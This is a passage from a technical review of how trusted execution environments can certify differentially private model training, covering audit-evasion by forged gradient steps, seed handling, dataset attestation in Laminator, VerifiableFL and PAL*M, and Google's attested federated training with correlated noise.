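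The TEE can't use a stricter limit, because the largest honest difference in the RoBERTa runs was also 0.0078C. The GPT-2 settings have a stricter limit of 0.0049C and smaller batches. A swap there can change the average by as much as 0.031C in batches of 64 and 0.0625C in batches of 32, so an audit would usually catch it. For CIFAR-10, a swap again stays within the upper limit.

Ge and colleagues do prove a bound on the total deviation a trainer can hide in this way over a whole run. For RoBERTa, a run whose deviations total more than 5.48C passes with a probability of at most 5%. They present this as a limit on how far the trainer can steer the model, where 5.48C equals roughly five or six fully forged steps. For privacy, a better unit is C/256, the most that one record can contribute to an average, and 5.48C equals about 1,400 such contributions.

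### What one forged step can do to ε

On an unaudited step, the trainer isn't limited to small deviations. It can submit any vector of length up to C. Theorem 5.1 in the paper estimates how much this weakens the guarantee if it happens on M of T steps, with N records in the dataset:

ε′/ε ≈ √(1 + (M/T)(4N² − 1))

The paper gives no proof, but the formula follows from a short calculation. Let B be the batch size and σ the noise multiplier. On an honest step, Alice's record can move the average by C/B, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of σC/B. The ratio of shift to noise is 1/σ, and since she is in the batch with probability B/N, the effective ratio is B/(Nσ). On a forged step, the trainer can submit one vector of length C if Alice is in the data and the opposite vector if she isn't. The two vectors differ by 2C and no random sampling reduces the effect, so the ratio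 is 2B/σ, which is 2N times the honest value.

When the ratios are small, the ε of a long run is roughly proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared ratios. Each honest step counts as 1 in that sum and each forged step as 4N², so the total is T − M + 4N²M. Dividing this by T gives the expression under the root.

For QQP, T is 14,210. With M = 50, the formula gives a factor of about 43,000, which would raise ε from 2 to about 86,000. Ge and colleagues write that the factor can reach "hundreds in practical settings", but with 50 forged steps it is about 3,400 even for WebNLG, the smallest of their language datasets.

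The approximation fails with even one forged step, because it assumes that each step shifts the result by much less than the noise. One forged step on QQP can shift it by about 790 standard deviations. For shifts that large, ε grows with the square of the shift rather than in proportion to it. Calculated directly, ε is more than 300,000 for one forged step and more than 15 million for fifty. The exact figures hardly matter, because an ε of 40 already allows an outcome's probability to change by a factor of e⁴⁰, which is more than 10¹⁷.

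These values assume an observer who sees the noisy gradient at every step. Someone who receives only the finished model sees less, and thousands of later steps may obscure the forged step's effect. But the privacy accounting behind the stated ε of 2 uses the same assumption, and the paper gives no other bound. So in the worst case, a trainer can void the guarantee with a single forged step and still have a 90% chance of receiving the certificate.

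### Would a trainer bother?

Ge and colleagues reply that the theorem describes an "extremely pessimistic attack" with no commercial purpose. A company that cheats wants a more accurate model, and concentrating forged steps on one person's record does little for accuracy. The researchers therefore tested attacks that a company might find useful.

In these attacks, the trainer also trains an ordinary model without privacy. On each forged step, it submits the gradient that moves the TEE's model closest to the ordinary one. The researchers tried three ways of choosing the target and concentrated the attacks around the part of training where a deviation has the most lasting effect. At ε = 2, forging 50 steps improved the result by less than one point on every task except Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, where it gained about 2.3 points. They therefore set 50 as the number of forged steps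 a verifier can tolerate missing.

They also tested whether the forged steps made the models leak more, using membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. One of the two attacks scored 0.62 against an ordinary model trained on Purchase (0.5 is pure guessing). It scored 0.52 against honest private models and against those with 40, 50 or 60 forged steps. On CIFAR-10 the scores were 0.62 without privacy and 0.50 or 0.51 with it, and forging again had no visible effect. The other attack's scores were noisier but also stayed far below those for ordinary models.

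This is fair evidence that a company can't gain much accuracy from a few forged steps at ε = 2. With weaker privacy, the attack becomes more attractive. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, 120 forged steps raised accuracy from 72% to as much as 85%. The TEE would almost certainly catch at least one of those steps at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.02, the faster of the two rates timed for CIFAR-10, it would miss all 120 about 9% of the time.

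The membership tests provide little evidence about the worst case. The attacks in the experiments pushed the model in a generally useful direction, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out attacks designed to leak as much as possible. No tests on finished models could rule out such attacks, as Bell and colleagues showed by constructing an undetectable backdoor.

The paper also considers forged gradients that average over κ people. If each person can change the gradient by at most 2C/κ, N² in the theorem becomes N²/κ². To keep the factor below 2 for QQP with 50 forged steps, κ would have to be about 25,000. The trainer's target in these attacks is a model trained without clipping or noise, and nothing limits how much that model depends on any one person. A trainer may also have reasons to cheat other than average accuracy, such as wanting the model to memorise one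 particularly valuable document.

The certificate gives an auditor good evidence that the trainer did not skip privacy protection for most of the run. It can't support the claim that ε is at most 2 for every person in the data, because a differential-privacy guarantee must hold regardless of anyone's motives.

### A batch function without a definition

Even if the trainer is honest on every step, the stated ε depends on how the batch function chooses records. In the pseudocode, the GPU and the TEE both call this function, BatchIdx, but the paper never defines it and says only that they share a batch-selection procedure.

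According to a footnote, the program in the forged-gradient experiments on language models reshuffled the data for each pass, cut it into fixed-size batches and dropped the last incomplete batch. The accountant then calculated ε at a sampling rate of B/N, as if the batches were random samples. Ge and colleagues justify this as a common practice and cite *Scalable DP-SGD*, which had warned that the practice understates ε.

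The length check in step 3 suggests that the certified protocol also uses batches of a fixed size, though the footnote doesn't establish this. The check relies on the fact that the average of vectors no longer than C is also no longer than C. But the GPU divides the sum by a fixed number B, so if a batch contains more than B records, as a Poisson batch often would, an honest result can be longer than C. This would seldom happen in practice, because the longest honest average in the experiments was 0.65C.

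If the batch function reshuffles, the trainer should report the ε for using each record once per pass, unless it has a valid analysis of shuffling. Over ten passes, each QQP record is used in at most ten steps, and the formula for Gaussian noise gives an ε of about 35 instead of 2. A certificate that reported 2 would therefore be wrong even if the run was honest.

This would be easy to fix, because the protocol works with any rule that both sides can compute from a seed. With Poisson sampling, each side would need a pseudorandom number for every record at every step, about 5.2 billion for the QQP run. Balls-and-bins sampling needs only one per record per pass, or 3.6 million in total. Truncating large batches to B records, as VaultGemma's loader does, would keep the length check valid. An auditor should find the definition of BatchIdx in the attested source code before checking anything else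 in the certificate.

### Who learns the seeds

The trainer knows every batch from the beginning, because the GPU needs the batch seed to fetch the records. It also learns each step's noise as soon as it submits that step's gradient. The privacy guarantee therefore holds only against people who receive the finished model without learning the batch seed or the noise seed, and not against the trainer.

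Withholding the noise seed would make little difference. The trainer knows the gradient it submitted, and the GPU needs the updated weights for the next step. The trainer could generally work out the noise by comparing the weights before and after the update.

This does no direct harm if the company already holds the data in readable form, but the seeds could leak through a log file, a backup or an employee. A recipient of the model who also had the batch seed would know which steps used Alice's record. For a QQP record in ten batches, ε against that person would be about 35, even if the program had sampled perfectly. If the recipient had the noise seeds as well, they could generate the noise and account for it, so no finite ε would apply. The TEE's certificate can't show whether the seeds have leaked, because the trainer can copy them at any time, even years after the run.

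The design also doesn't suit hospitals that pool encrypted records on a machine they don't trust. The GPU handles the records in readable form, so the operator would see the data as well as the sample.

### Other systems that check a sample of the work

The idea of auditing random parts of a training run in a TEE is older than its use for privacy. In federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and share only the results, TrustFL lets each participant train on a GPU and then checks random parts of the work in a TEE. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports that this is 10 to 100 times faster than training entirely in the TEE. TrustFL picks fresh training data by a deterministic rule, so the TEE can work out which records the participant should have used.

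*GOAT* (2020) randomly checks GPU training from inside Intel's SGX, without making the GPU wait for the results. GINN, the later version of the system, also clips gradients. This limits how far one unchecked step can move the model, so an attacker has to cheat repeatedly and is easier to catch.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. AFTUNE runs its checks after training. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few steps. During training, the company stores the values at the edges of each block and sends the customer hashes of those values. The customer later picks some blocks, and a TEE recomputes them from the stored values. Because each block contains only part of the model, the method also works for models too large for the TEE's memory.

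This arrangement would help a privacy audit because the stored values would let a suspicious auditor have more steps checked after training ends. The auditor could also have the TEE select all the steps in which a particular record should have appeared. In Ge and colleagues' protocol, the number of audited steps is settled by the time training ends. However, the company would have to keep a large amount of data, and AFTUNE does not address differential privacy. AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences between the original and the repeated calculation, so a swapped record might still go unnoticed.

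Reproducing the GPU's arithmetic exactly could remove that weakness. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of which parts of a fine-tuning run are most worth repeating, mentions Hawkeye, a system that reproduces NVIDIA GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. If a TEE could repeat a whole DP-SGD step exactly, it would need no tolerance, and an audit of that step would catch even one swapped record. To do so, the TEE would also have to reproduce the GPU's clipping and summation bit for bit.

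## Attesting each training step and the dataset: Laminator and VerifiableFL

A TEE has to repeat training steps only when hardware outside it computed them. If the whole run takes place inside TEEs, the attested program can record what it did and have the hardware sign the record. A report made at launch doesn't show what the program did later. Suppose a trainer launches the same approved DP-SGD program twice, once on the declared dataset and once on a version with a hundred copies of Alice's record. Both launches produce the same measurement because the program is the same. To tell the runs apart, an auditor needs a signed statement of which data the program used and which model it produced.

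The hardware already supports such statements. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describes an attestation as a certificate that some data came from software with a certain hash. The data can be a challenge, a public key, or a hash of the program's inputs and outputs.

### Tying a model to its data

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this field to make the claims in model cards checkable. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's training and performance. Laminator runs ordinary PyTorch code inside Intel's SGX. A training run goes as follows.

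1. The TEE loads the training program. The measurement covers the script, PyTorch and every other file the program relies on.
2. The program reads the dataset, the network's design and the training configuration into protected memory, hashing each file as it reads it.
3. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. It puts a hash of its statement into the report, and the hardware signs the report.

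The statement links the hashes of the dataset, the design, the configuration and the model. Because the program hashes the same bytes it trains on, the trainer can't swap a file between the check and the training. Turning off the noise in the configuration file would change the statement, even if the launch measurement didn't cover that file.

Other programs in the system sign statements about how an attribute is distributed in a dataset (such as the ratio of women to men), how accurate, fair or robust a model is on a test set, and which model gave which answer to a query. A verifier links the statements by matching hashes. For example, if the same model hash appears in a training statement and an accuracy statement, both are about the same model. Outside organisations can add certificates for facts that no computation can establish, such as where a dataset came from.

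The verifier also keeps a list of the claims it accepts from each program. For each approved program measurement, the list has a template that fixes some fields of the statement and leaves others open. Without this list, a trainer could write a program that printed "accuracy: 99%" and have the hardware sign the output.

The statements take little time to produce. For six small models, hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time. The percentages are low partly because training on a CPU inside SGX is slow, so the absolute times are more informative. A hardware signature took 15 to 32 milliseconds, and hashing 100 MB of images took about 1.1 seconds. By comparison, training a model with two million parameters for five passes over 37,500 film reviews took 59 hours.

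### Adding the sampling rule and the seed

Laminator does not include a statement about random batches, but Duddu and colleagues say it can attest any property expressible in Python, such as the steps of DP-SGD. They warn that such an attestation would confirm only that the program used differential privacy, not that the implementation or the guarantee was correct.

For an auditor to work out ε from it, a statement about sampling would need to contain:

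- the sampling rule, its rate or batch size, any ceiling on the batch, and the number of steps
- the clipping limit, the noise multiplier and the definition of neighbouring datasets
- the hash of the dataset and the number of records
- a commitment to the seed, the auditor's random number and the entry in the public log
- the hashes of the starting weights and the finished weights.

The template could require "Poisson" in the sampling-rule field and accept any seed commitment. However, a program that shuffles could also write "Poisson" there, so whoever approves the program has to read its sampler code first.

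Training configurations often include the seed as an ordinary setting, so an auditor, who needs the configuration to learn the sampling rate, would also learn the seed. Publishing a plain hash of the seed instead might not protect it. If the seed has only 32 bits, a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities within minutes. The program should use a long seed and publish a commitment to it that includes a random value.

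### Datasets that don't fit in memory

Laminator hashes a dataset while loading it. That is harder when the dataset stays on a disk under the trainer's control and the program fetches records in random order. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the approach to language models, using Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Their program turns each record it reads, together with its position i in the dataset, into a large number, and multiplies these numbers modulo a prime p:

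H = h(record 1, 1) · h(record 2, 2) · … · h(record n, n) mod p

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so every shuffle of the same dataset gives the same H. Training GPT-2 took 425 minutes with this method and 401 minutes without it. When the whole dataset fitted in protected memory, a single ordinary hash took about two seconds.

Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that the method only works if the program reads every record exactly once. It therefore works for shuffling, the sampling method for which trainers most often report too low an ε, but not for Poisson sampling, which uses some records several times and others never. With Poisson sampling, the product wouldn't match the dataset's hash, and publishing it would also leak information about how often each record took part.

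Balls-and-bins sampling would fit, because it also uses every record once per pass. With balanced sampling, which uses every record exactly k times, the final product should equal H^k. For Poisson sampling, the paper's alternative is a Merkle tree, which VeriDP uses to prove that records belong to a dataset. Checking one record among a million takes about 20 hashes. In each case, the trainer can see which records the program fetches from the disk, so the sample is secret only from other people.

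Hashing each record took about 2.4 milliseconds. At that speed, hashing VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences would take roughly 350 days of processor time, though the trainer could spread the work over many cores. A variant based on elliptic curves took about half as long.

### Recording each step of a shared training run

Laminator produces one attestation for a whole training run on one machine. In federated learning, data providers that don't trust each other share the training, and a model provider combines their results and sends out a new model for each round. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024), in *VerifiableFL*, argue that attesting each participant's program at launch isn't enough, because a data provider could skip a step in one round, such as filtering its data, without changing the launch report.

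They also object that existing designs rely on the TEE to keep secrets. A typical design attests a program once and then trusts every message that arrives over its encrypted connection. An attacker who extracts the connection's key through a side channel can impersonate the program and send any model update. A training certificate has the same weakness if the program signs it with a key it created at launch. Having the hardware sign the finished certificate directly would be safer, and it takes a few milliseconds.

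Guo and colleagues propose a new kind of environment called an exclave. The hardware stops the operator from changing the program or its data, but the operator can read everything except the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. Real exclaves would need changes to AMD's firmware, so the prototype emulates them with a virtual security chip on AMD's SEV-SNP. This makes its protection slightly weaker than the design intends.

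In each round, separate exclaves train the local model, add noise to the update, combine the updates and produce the new model. Each exclave signs a record containing the hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. The auditor connects two records when an output hash of one matches an input hash of the other. The connected records form a graph from the providers' datasets to the final model.

In this graph, the auditor can check five things:

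- every record comes from an approved program
- nobody changed the data on its way from one task to the next
- no provider bypassed the noise task, and the model provider left nobody out
- each provider used the same dataset in every round
- any required filtering program produced that dataset.

Across six models with up to 124 million parameters, the system ran 5% to 11% slower than unprotected training, while ordinary confidential virtual machines ran 1% to 7% slower. For a simulated run with 100 providers and 1,000 rounds, the auditor needed 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage.

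Guo and colleagues define a record as proof that the code turned a given input into a given output at least once, so a record doesn't show how many times the code ran. If the noise task draws fresh random numbers each time, a provider can run it a thousand times on the same update and send on the version it likes best. Guo and colleagues note that withholding records makes the graph inconsistent, but this applies only to records that later steps depend on. No later step depends on the 999 rejected versions, so the auditor would still see a complete and valid graph.

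This is seed grinding done one round at a time. As with rollback attacks, the noise task could prevent it by deriving its random numbers from an agreed seed and the round number. But an exclave can't hide that seed from its operator, so this fix wouldn't protect records that several hospitals pool on one machine.

### A record for every batch

VerifiableFL makes one training record per provider per round, and each record may cover many batches. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verifiable federated learning, recommends evidence that ties the released model to a specified transcript of the training. For DP-SGD, the most detailed transcript would list the data records in every batch, which would remove the privacy amplification from subsampling against anyone who read the transcript.

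Showing an auditor the contents of even one batch would greatly weaken the privacy guarantee for the sequences in it. If Google did this with a single VaultGemma batch, the standard formula for Gaussian noise would give the roughly 518,000 sequences in it an ε of about 11 against that auditor from that step alone, compared with the published ε of 2.0 for all 100,000 steps.

Replacing the list with its hash doesn't solve the problem. Differential privacy has to hold even against someone who knows everything about the batch except whether Alice is in it. That person can hash the list with and without her and see which result matches. The hash must therefore include a secret random value, which makes it a commitment. The commitment's size also mustn't depend on the number of records in the batch.

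The sum of the clipped gradients is even more sensitive. If a record contains a plain hash of the sum before noise is added, the same person can compute both possible sums and compare their hashes. The noise then gives no protection, so no ε applies. Guo and colleagues add a random salt to the hash of the dataset but describe the hashes of other inputs and outputs as ordinary. Because training and adding noise are separate tasks, a plain hash of the model update without noise would appear in two records. Rounding differences would make it hard to recompute the update exactly, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on that. A safer design would clip, sum and add noise in a single task, so that no record contains a hash of the intermediate result.

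A suitable record for one DP-SGD step could look like this.

| Item | How it appears in the record |
|---|---|
| Run and step number | In plain form |
| Sampling rule, rate, clipping limit and noise multiplier | In plain form |
| Dataset | Salted hash, the same in every record |
| Seed | Commitment, the same in every record |
| Records in the batch | Commitment of fixed size, or left out |
| Sum of gradients before noise | Left out |
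| Weights before and after the step | Ordinary hashes |

The hashes of the weights don't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is calculated on the assumption that everyone can see the noisy result of each step. The auditor checks that the steps run from 1 to T without gaps, that each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, and that the dataset and the seed never change. If one attested program both draws the batch and computes the gradients, the record doesn't need to mention the batch, because the code, the seed and the step number determine it. If one program draws the batch and another uses it, a commitment to the batch lets the auditor check that both refer to the same list.

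Hashing the weights would probably take the most time. Guo and colleagues measured 687 milliseconds to hash 1 GB on a small virtual machine and about 4 milliseconds to sign the result. VaultGemma's weights take up 4 GB at four bytes per parameter, so hashing them after each of 100,000 steps would take about three days at that speed, and signing would add about seven minutes.

For a run inside a single TEE, such a log adds little beyond one signed statement at the end, because the attested code already determines what happens between start and finish. The log becomes useful when the run is spread over several machines, resumes after a crash or may need closer inspection later. In an inspection, a second attested program, rather than the auditor, should open the commitments inside its own TEE, repeat the step and report only whether it matched.

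### What the hash of a dataset leaves open

A hash proves that two datasets are identical, but not that each person contributed only one record. Suppose the dataset contains ten copies of Alice's record, and each step uses Poisson sampling with q = 0.01. The probability that a batch contains at least one copy is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

Alice therefore influences 9.6% of the steps instead of 1%. In about 0.4% of the steps, the batch contains two or more copies, and each gets its own clipping limit. If the mechanism has a pure guarantee of ε = 1 per record, the ten copies raise Alice's ε after sampling from about 0.017 to about 0.17, even though every signature, hash and batch would still be correct.

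Duplicates can also arise innocently, as they did in the tests of VerifiableFL. CIFAR-10 was too small for four providers, so Guo and colleagues copied it four times before dividing it among them. In a real deployment, an auditor might not notice such copies, because the salt that protects each provider's dataset hash also makes two providers with identical data publish different hashes.

If the hash is the root of a Merkle tree with one leaf per record, the trainer can prove to Alice that her record is in the dataset, but not that it occurs only once. VerifiableFL's tree covers disk blocks rather than records, so it would not give her a direct proof that her record is included.

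She could also have the attested program report how often it used her record. With q = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the count should be close to 100 and rarely fall outside 70 to 130. But if the program counted only the copy she knew about, the count would look normal however many other copies there were. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) likewise gives participants a role in auditing the server.

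An attested preprocessing step can look for copies across the whole dataset. Chantasantitam and colleagues have a statement for preprocessing that ties the hash of the original data to the hash of the processed data. Another statement ties a dataset's ordinary hash to its order-independent hash, so the auditor can follow the chain into training. VerifiableFL can also run a filter as an attested step. A program that removed abusive text took 257 seconds per provider, or about 2% of the time for training GPT-2. A program that removed exact duplicates could replace it.

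Finding all of one person's records is harder, because the trainer could store copies of Alice's record under invented names. The preprocessing program would need outside evidence, such as a signature from the hospital that treated her, and would accept only one signed record per patient. If people legitimately have several records, the training program can sample people instead of records. It includes each person with probability q, adds up the gradients of all that person's records and clips the total. The stated ε then applies to a whole person, if the identities are genuine.

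The preprocessing rule can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose it deletes every record that closely resembles another one, and the dataset contains 50 records that resemble Alice's but not each other. The program keeps all 50 if her record is absent and deletes them all if it is present. Her presence changes 50 other records in the training data, but the accountant computes the guarantee for a change of one. An auditor can find such a rule by reading the attested preprocessing code, and should prefer a rule that handles each person's records separately.

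## Google's attested federated systems and guarantees without random sampling

Laminator and VerifiableFL are research prototypes, but Google already runs attested programs on data from millions of phones and now uses them to train language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. The phones upload encrypted data that only published programs can decrypt, and the stated privacy loss doesn't depend on choosing batches at random.

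### What Google has deployed

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design. Google first used it to find new words that many Gboard users type. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, with an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, per device per week. The older method guaranteed only ε = 10 per device per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The new ε also accumulates, and by basic composition it could total about 57 for a phone that contributes every week for a year.

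*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the second deployment, which analyses transcripts from Google's Recorder app. A four-billion-parameter language model sorts the transcripts by topic inside a TEE, and only a noisy count for each topic leaves the TEE.

In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still called model training a "highly promising frontier" for these systems. Less than a year later, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google had put training into production. The models have at most 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, and train on ordinary processors in as few as 14 machines.

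### From the phone to the attested program

Laminator issues a certificate after training. Google's system instead restricts what anyone can do with the data before a phone uploads it.

1. Google writes an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data. For training, the policy contains the full text of a Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a public log.
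2. A key management service, which runs in several TEEs, creates an encryption key.
3. The phone downloads the key, the policy and the evidence for both. If its checks succeed, it encrypts its training examples, binds them to the policy and uploads them. It has no further part in the training.
4. Google later starts a TEE to run the program. The key service compares this TEE's attestation report with the policy, and releases the decryption keys only if they match.
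5. The program hands out the gradient calculations to other TEEs, after checking their attestation reports too.
6. The program adds noise and releases the model. Each release must update a record that the key service keeps.

The program enforces a limit on the privacy loss. In an example policy that Daly and colleagues publish, the Python code contains a maximum, and the program stops with an error if the loss it calculates is higher. Google can supply unpublished settings when the program starts, but an auditor can read how the program uses them and check that no setting gets around the maximum.

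The key service's record prevents repeated runs. When a program starts, the TEE checks the record to make sure this is either the first run or the continuation of an interrupted one. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its encrypted state after every round. If it crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205. It can't resume from an earlier state, because it would then release the model for round 200 again with different noise, and the two versions together would reveal more than one version alone.

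Google can't erase the record alone by restarting the key service, because a restart would also erase the decryption keys, which are in the same memory. For a given set of uploads, the record therefore replaces the public log of started runs that an ordinary trainer would need. Google can still collect new uploads from the same phones under another policy, so an auditor has to add up the privacy losses from all the uploads.

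An earlier version of the key service, called the ledger, counted the uses of each upload. This became a bottleneck, according to the source-code page for Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*. Each processing program now keeps its own account, which can be as short as a single date, with no budget left for any data from before it. The auditor must therefore check the accounting in every program that a policy allows.

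### What a phone checks and what an auditor can check

A phone checks signatures and log entries automatically. It doesn't read the Python program or work out whether the noise is sufficient.

| Question | Phone, before uploading | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the key service run in a genuine TEE? | Checks the attestation evidence | Can examine the evidence that a phone has saved |
| Has Google published the key service's software? | Checks for proof of a log entry | Can find the entry, read the source code and rebuild the software |
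| Has Google published the access policy? | Checks for proof of a log entry | Can read the policy and every program it allows |
| Does the program protect privacy as stated? | Relies on Google's signature | Can check the code and the mathematics |
| Which settings did Google supply for a run? | Doesn't check | Can see only how the program limits them |
| How often did the program run? | Doesn't check | Can see only how often it may run |

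Without the log, Google could show auditors a strict policy and send a lax one to certain phones. The log lets an auditor list every policy that a phone could accept, without examining any phones. Google uses Rekor, a log run by an independent non-profit organisation. Entries stay visible permanently, so a bad policy would leave evidence, but Google could still collect data under it until somebody noticed. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature on each policy. The production system they describe doesn't use this option.

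Rebuilding the software may also take work. Cheu and colleagues describe it as reproducible from open source code, while Google Parfait calls a verifiable link between source code and finished program the "eventual goal". The phone's software doesn't run in a TEE. Google publishes the code that checks and encrypts the data, but that code is built into apps that may be proprietary.

This evidence sets an upper bound on the privacy loss from anything Google could compute from the uploads. An auditor can't use it to find the exact ε of the model on a particular phone. Daly and colleagues don't describe a signed statement that links a finished model to the run that produced it.

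### Whether the guarantee needs random sampling

The analytics programs count every upload, limit how much each can contribute, and add noise to the totals. Their guarantee involves no sampling.

One of them does split uploads at random, for cases where an analyst doesn't know how many topics a typical device contributes to. The program randomly assigns each upload to one of two groups, with unequal probabilities. It estimates the number of topics per device from one group and computes the final counts from the other. Both calculations satisfy the stated ε, and no upload enters both, so the whole procedure satisfies it too. A badly skewed split might make the estimate poor, but the guarantee would still hold as long as one person's data didn't influence which group other people's uploads went into.

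Training usually relies on random sampling, but phones are hard to sample randomly. In Google's older system, phones computed the gradients themselves, and could do so only while charging and on Wi-Fi. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so privacy accounting that assumes Poisson sampling would not apply.

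Google therefore used DP-FTRL, a private version of the "follow the regularised leader" method. Takagi and Hasegawa explain that DP-FTRL doesn't need subsampling or shuffling, which are difficult when participants drop out. The new system could sample properly because all the uploads are available before training starts. But the operator can see which encrypted uploads the program fetches in each round, so Daly and colleagues don't claim any privacy amplification.

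### Noise that partly cancels

DP-SGD adds independent noise at every step, and the noise accumulates in the model. DP-FTRL correlates the noise across steps so that later noise cancels part of the earlier noise.

Suppose training lasts six rounds and x₁ to x₆ are the sums of the clipped gradients, with a clipping limit of 1. In round t the program releases x_t + n_t. It draws a fresh Gaussian number z_t with standard deviation σ, and calculates the noise as

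n₁ = z₁, and n_t = z_t − ½ · n_(t−1) for later rounds

The model after six rounds depends on the total of the six releases. The noise in that total has a variance of only about 3.1σ², compared with 6σ² if the noise were independent.

The cancellation has a price. An observer can add half of each release to the next one and get

x_t + ½ · x_(t−1) + z_t

This removes the cancellation and leaves six numbers with independent noise. If Alice takes part in one round, she shifts one of these numbers by up to 1 and the next by up to ½. For Gaussian noise, the privacy loss depends on the sum of the squared shifts, Δ²:

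ρ = Δ² / (2σ²)

The quantity ρ is the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Google uses for its training budgets. A privacy accountant can convert ρ into ε and δ.

If Alice takes part in rounds 1, 3 and 5, her shifts are 1, ½, 1, ½, 1 and ½, so Δ² is 3.75. If she takes part in rounds 1, 2 and 3, her contributions overlap, so the shifts are 1, 1½, 1½ and ½, and Δ² rises to 5.75. The table shows the standard deviation of the noise that the six-round total needs for ρ = 0.5.

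| Rounds in which Alice takes part | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 4.24 | 3.41 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.24 | 4.23 |
| All six | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Correlated noise helps in this example only if Alice's contributions are at least two rounds apart. The designer therefore needs to cap the number of contributions and set a minimum gap between them. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines the limit as at most k participations per person, with any two at least b rounds apart. The first row has k = 3 and b = 2. Without any restriction, the guarantees are no stronger than those from ordinary composition, as *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) notes.

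The general form uses matrices, which is why researchers call it matrix factorisation. Let X be the list of gradient sums, and A the matrix of ones on and below the diagonal, so that AX contains the running totals. The designer writes A as a product BC and the program releases

B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. In the example, C has ones on its diagonal and halves just below. C determines how far one person can shift the noisy values, and B determines how much noise ends up in the running totals. As *DMM* (2024) sets out, the sensitivity Δ is the largest shift that any permitted pattern of participation can cause. The designer looks for the pair of matrices that gives the least noise for the permitted patterns.

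For an English Gboard model trained for 5,000 rounds of 6,500 devices each, the older system could guarantee only that a device took part at most 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart. In the new system, the program has all 11.8 million uploads and can schedule them in advance, so each device takes part at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For ρ = 0.232, this lowers the noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

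Google then tested models on 3.5 million devices per group. The best new model had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to ε of roughly 4.1 and 7.5. Typing speed and how often people corrected suggestions did not change significantly. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

### A limit that a program can check

A participation limit is easier to verify than random sampling because a run either meets it or doesn't. The attested program can record how many times each upload has been used and in which round it was last used. Before each round, the program rejects any upload that has reached the maximum or was used too recently. Cycling through the uploads in a fixed order also works. With 11.8 million uploads and 6,500 per round, each upload comes up again after about 1,800 rounds.

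The program can also publish which encrypted uploads it used in each round. An auditor could then confirm the limit with a short script. Publishing this list doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the calculation of ρ already assumes that everyone knows the schedule. With random sampling, publishing the batches would remove the privacy amplification.

The auditor therefore no longer has to check how the program chose its batches or who could see them. Such a program also needs no oblivious shuffle to hide which uploads it reads. If it breaks the limit, the auditor can calculate the additional privacy loss. In the six-round example, a program that sets its noise to cover Alice's data in rounds 1, 3 and 5 but uses her data in rounds 1, 2 and 3 raises her ρ from 0.5 to about 0.77.

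The noise must still be random and secret, so it still needs the precautions against seed grinding. The system must also prevent the operator from learning the noise or the gradients through leaks like the one in the running time of Google's word-discovery program. For some analytics, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes an added layer of encryption that hides individual contributions even inside the TEE, but it supports only sums so far.

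The limit must also apply to people rather than files. If the operator submitted the same encrypted upload ten times under different names, a program that counted by name would treat the copies as uploads from ten devices. Eichner and colleagues list this attack among those their design must prevent, and an auditor should look for the code that rejects duplicates. The phone's software keeps a history of its contributions to avoid uploading the same examples twice, but nobody attests that software. A program that resumes after a crash must also restore the schedule, or it might use an upload again too soon. Daly and colleagues include the schedule in the saved state.

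### What giving up sampling costs

Daly and colleagues compare the new system with Google's older one, but not with DP-SGD that benefits from sampling. The table gives a rough comparison between the new system and DP-SGD with sampling for their English model. It shows the noise accumulated in the total of all 5,000 updates, as a multiple of the clipping limit, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The middle column comes from a standard accountant for Poisson sampling. The last column uses a well-known factorisation with B = C and the participation limit that Google achieved.

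| Privacy target | Independent noise, at most 3 participations, no sampling | Independent noise with Poisson sampling | Correlated noise with a participation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε ≈ 4.3 (ρ = 0.232) | 180 | 45 | 11 |
| ε = 0.1 | 6,600 | 260 | 390 |

By this measure, correlated noise does better than sampling at the privacy level Google uses, but worse at ε = 0.1. Without sampling, the noise has to grow almost in inverse proportion to ε. With sampling, it grows more slowly as ε falls.

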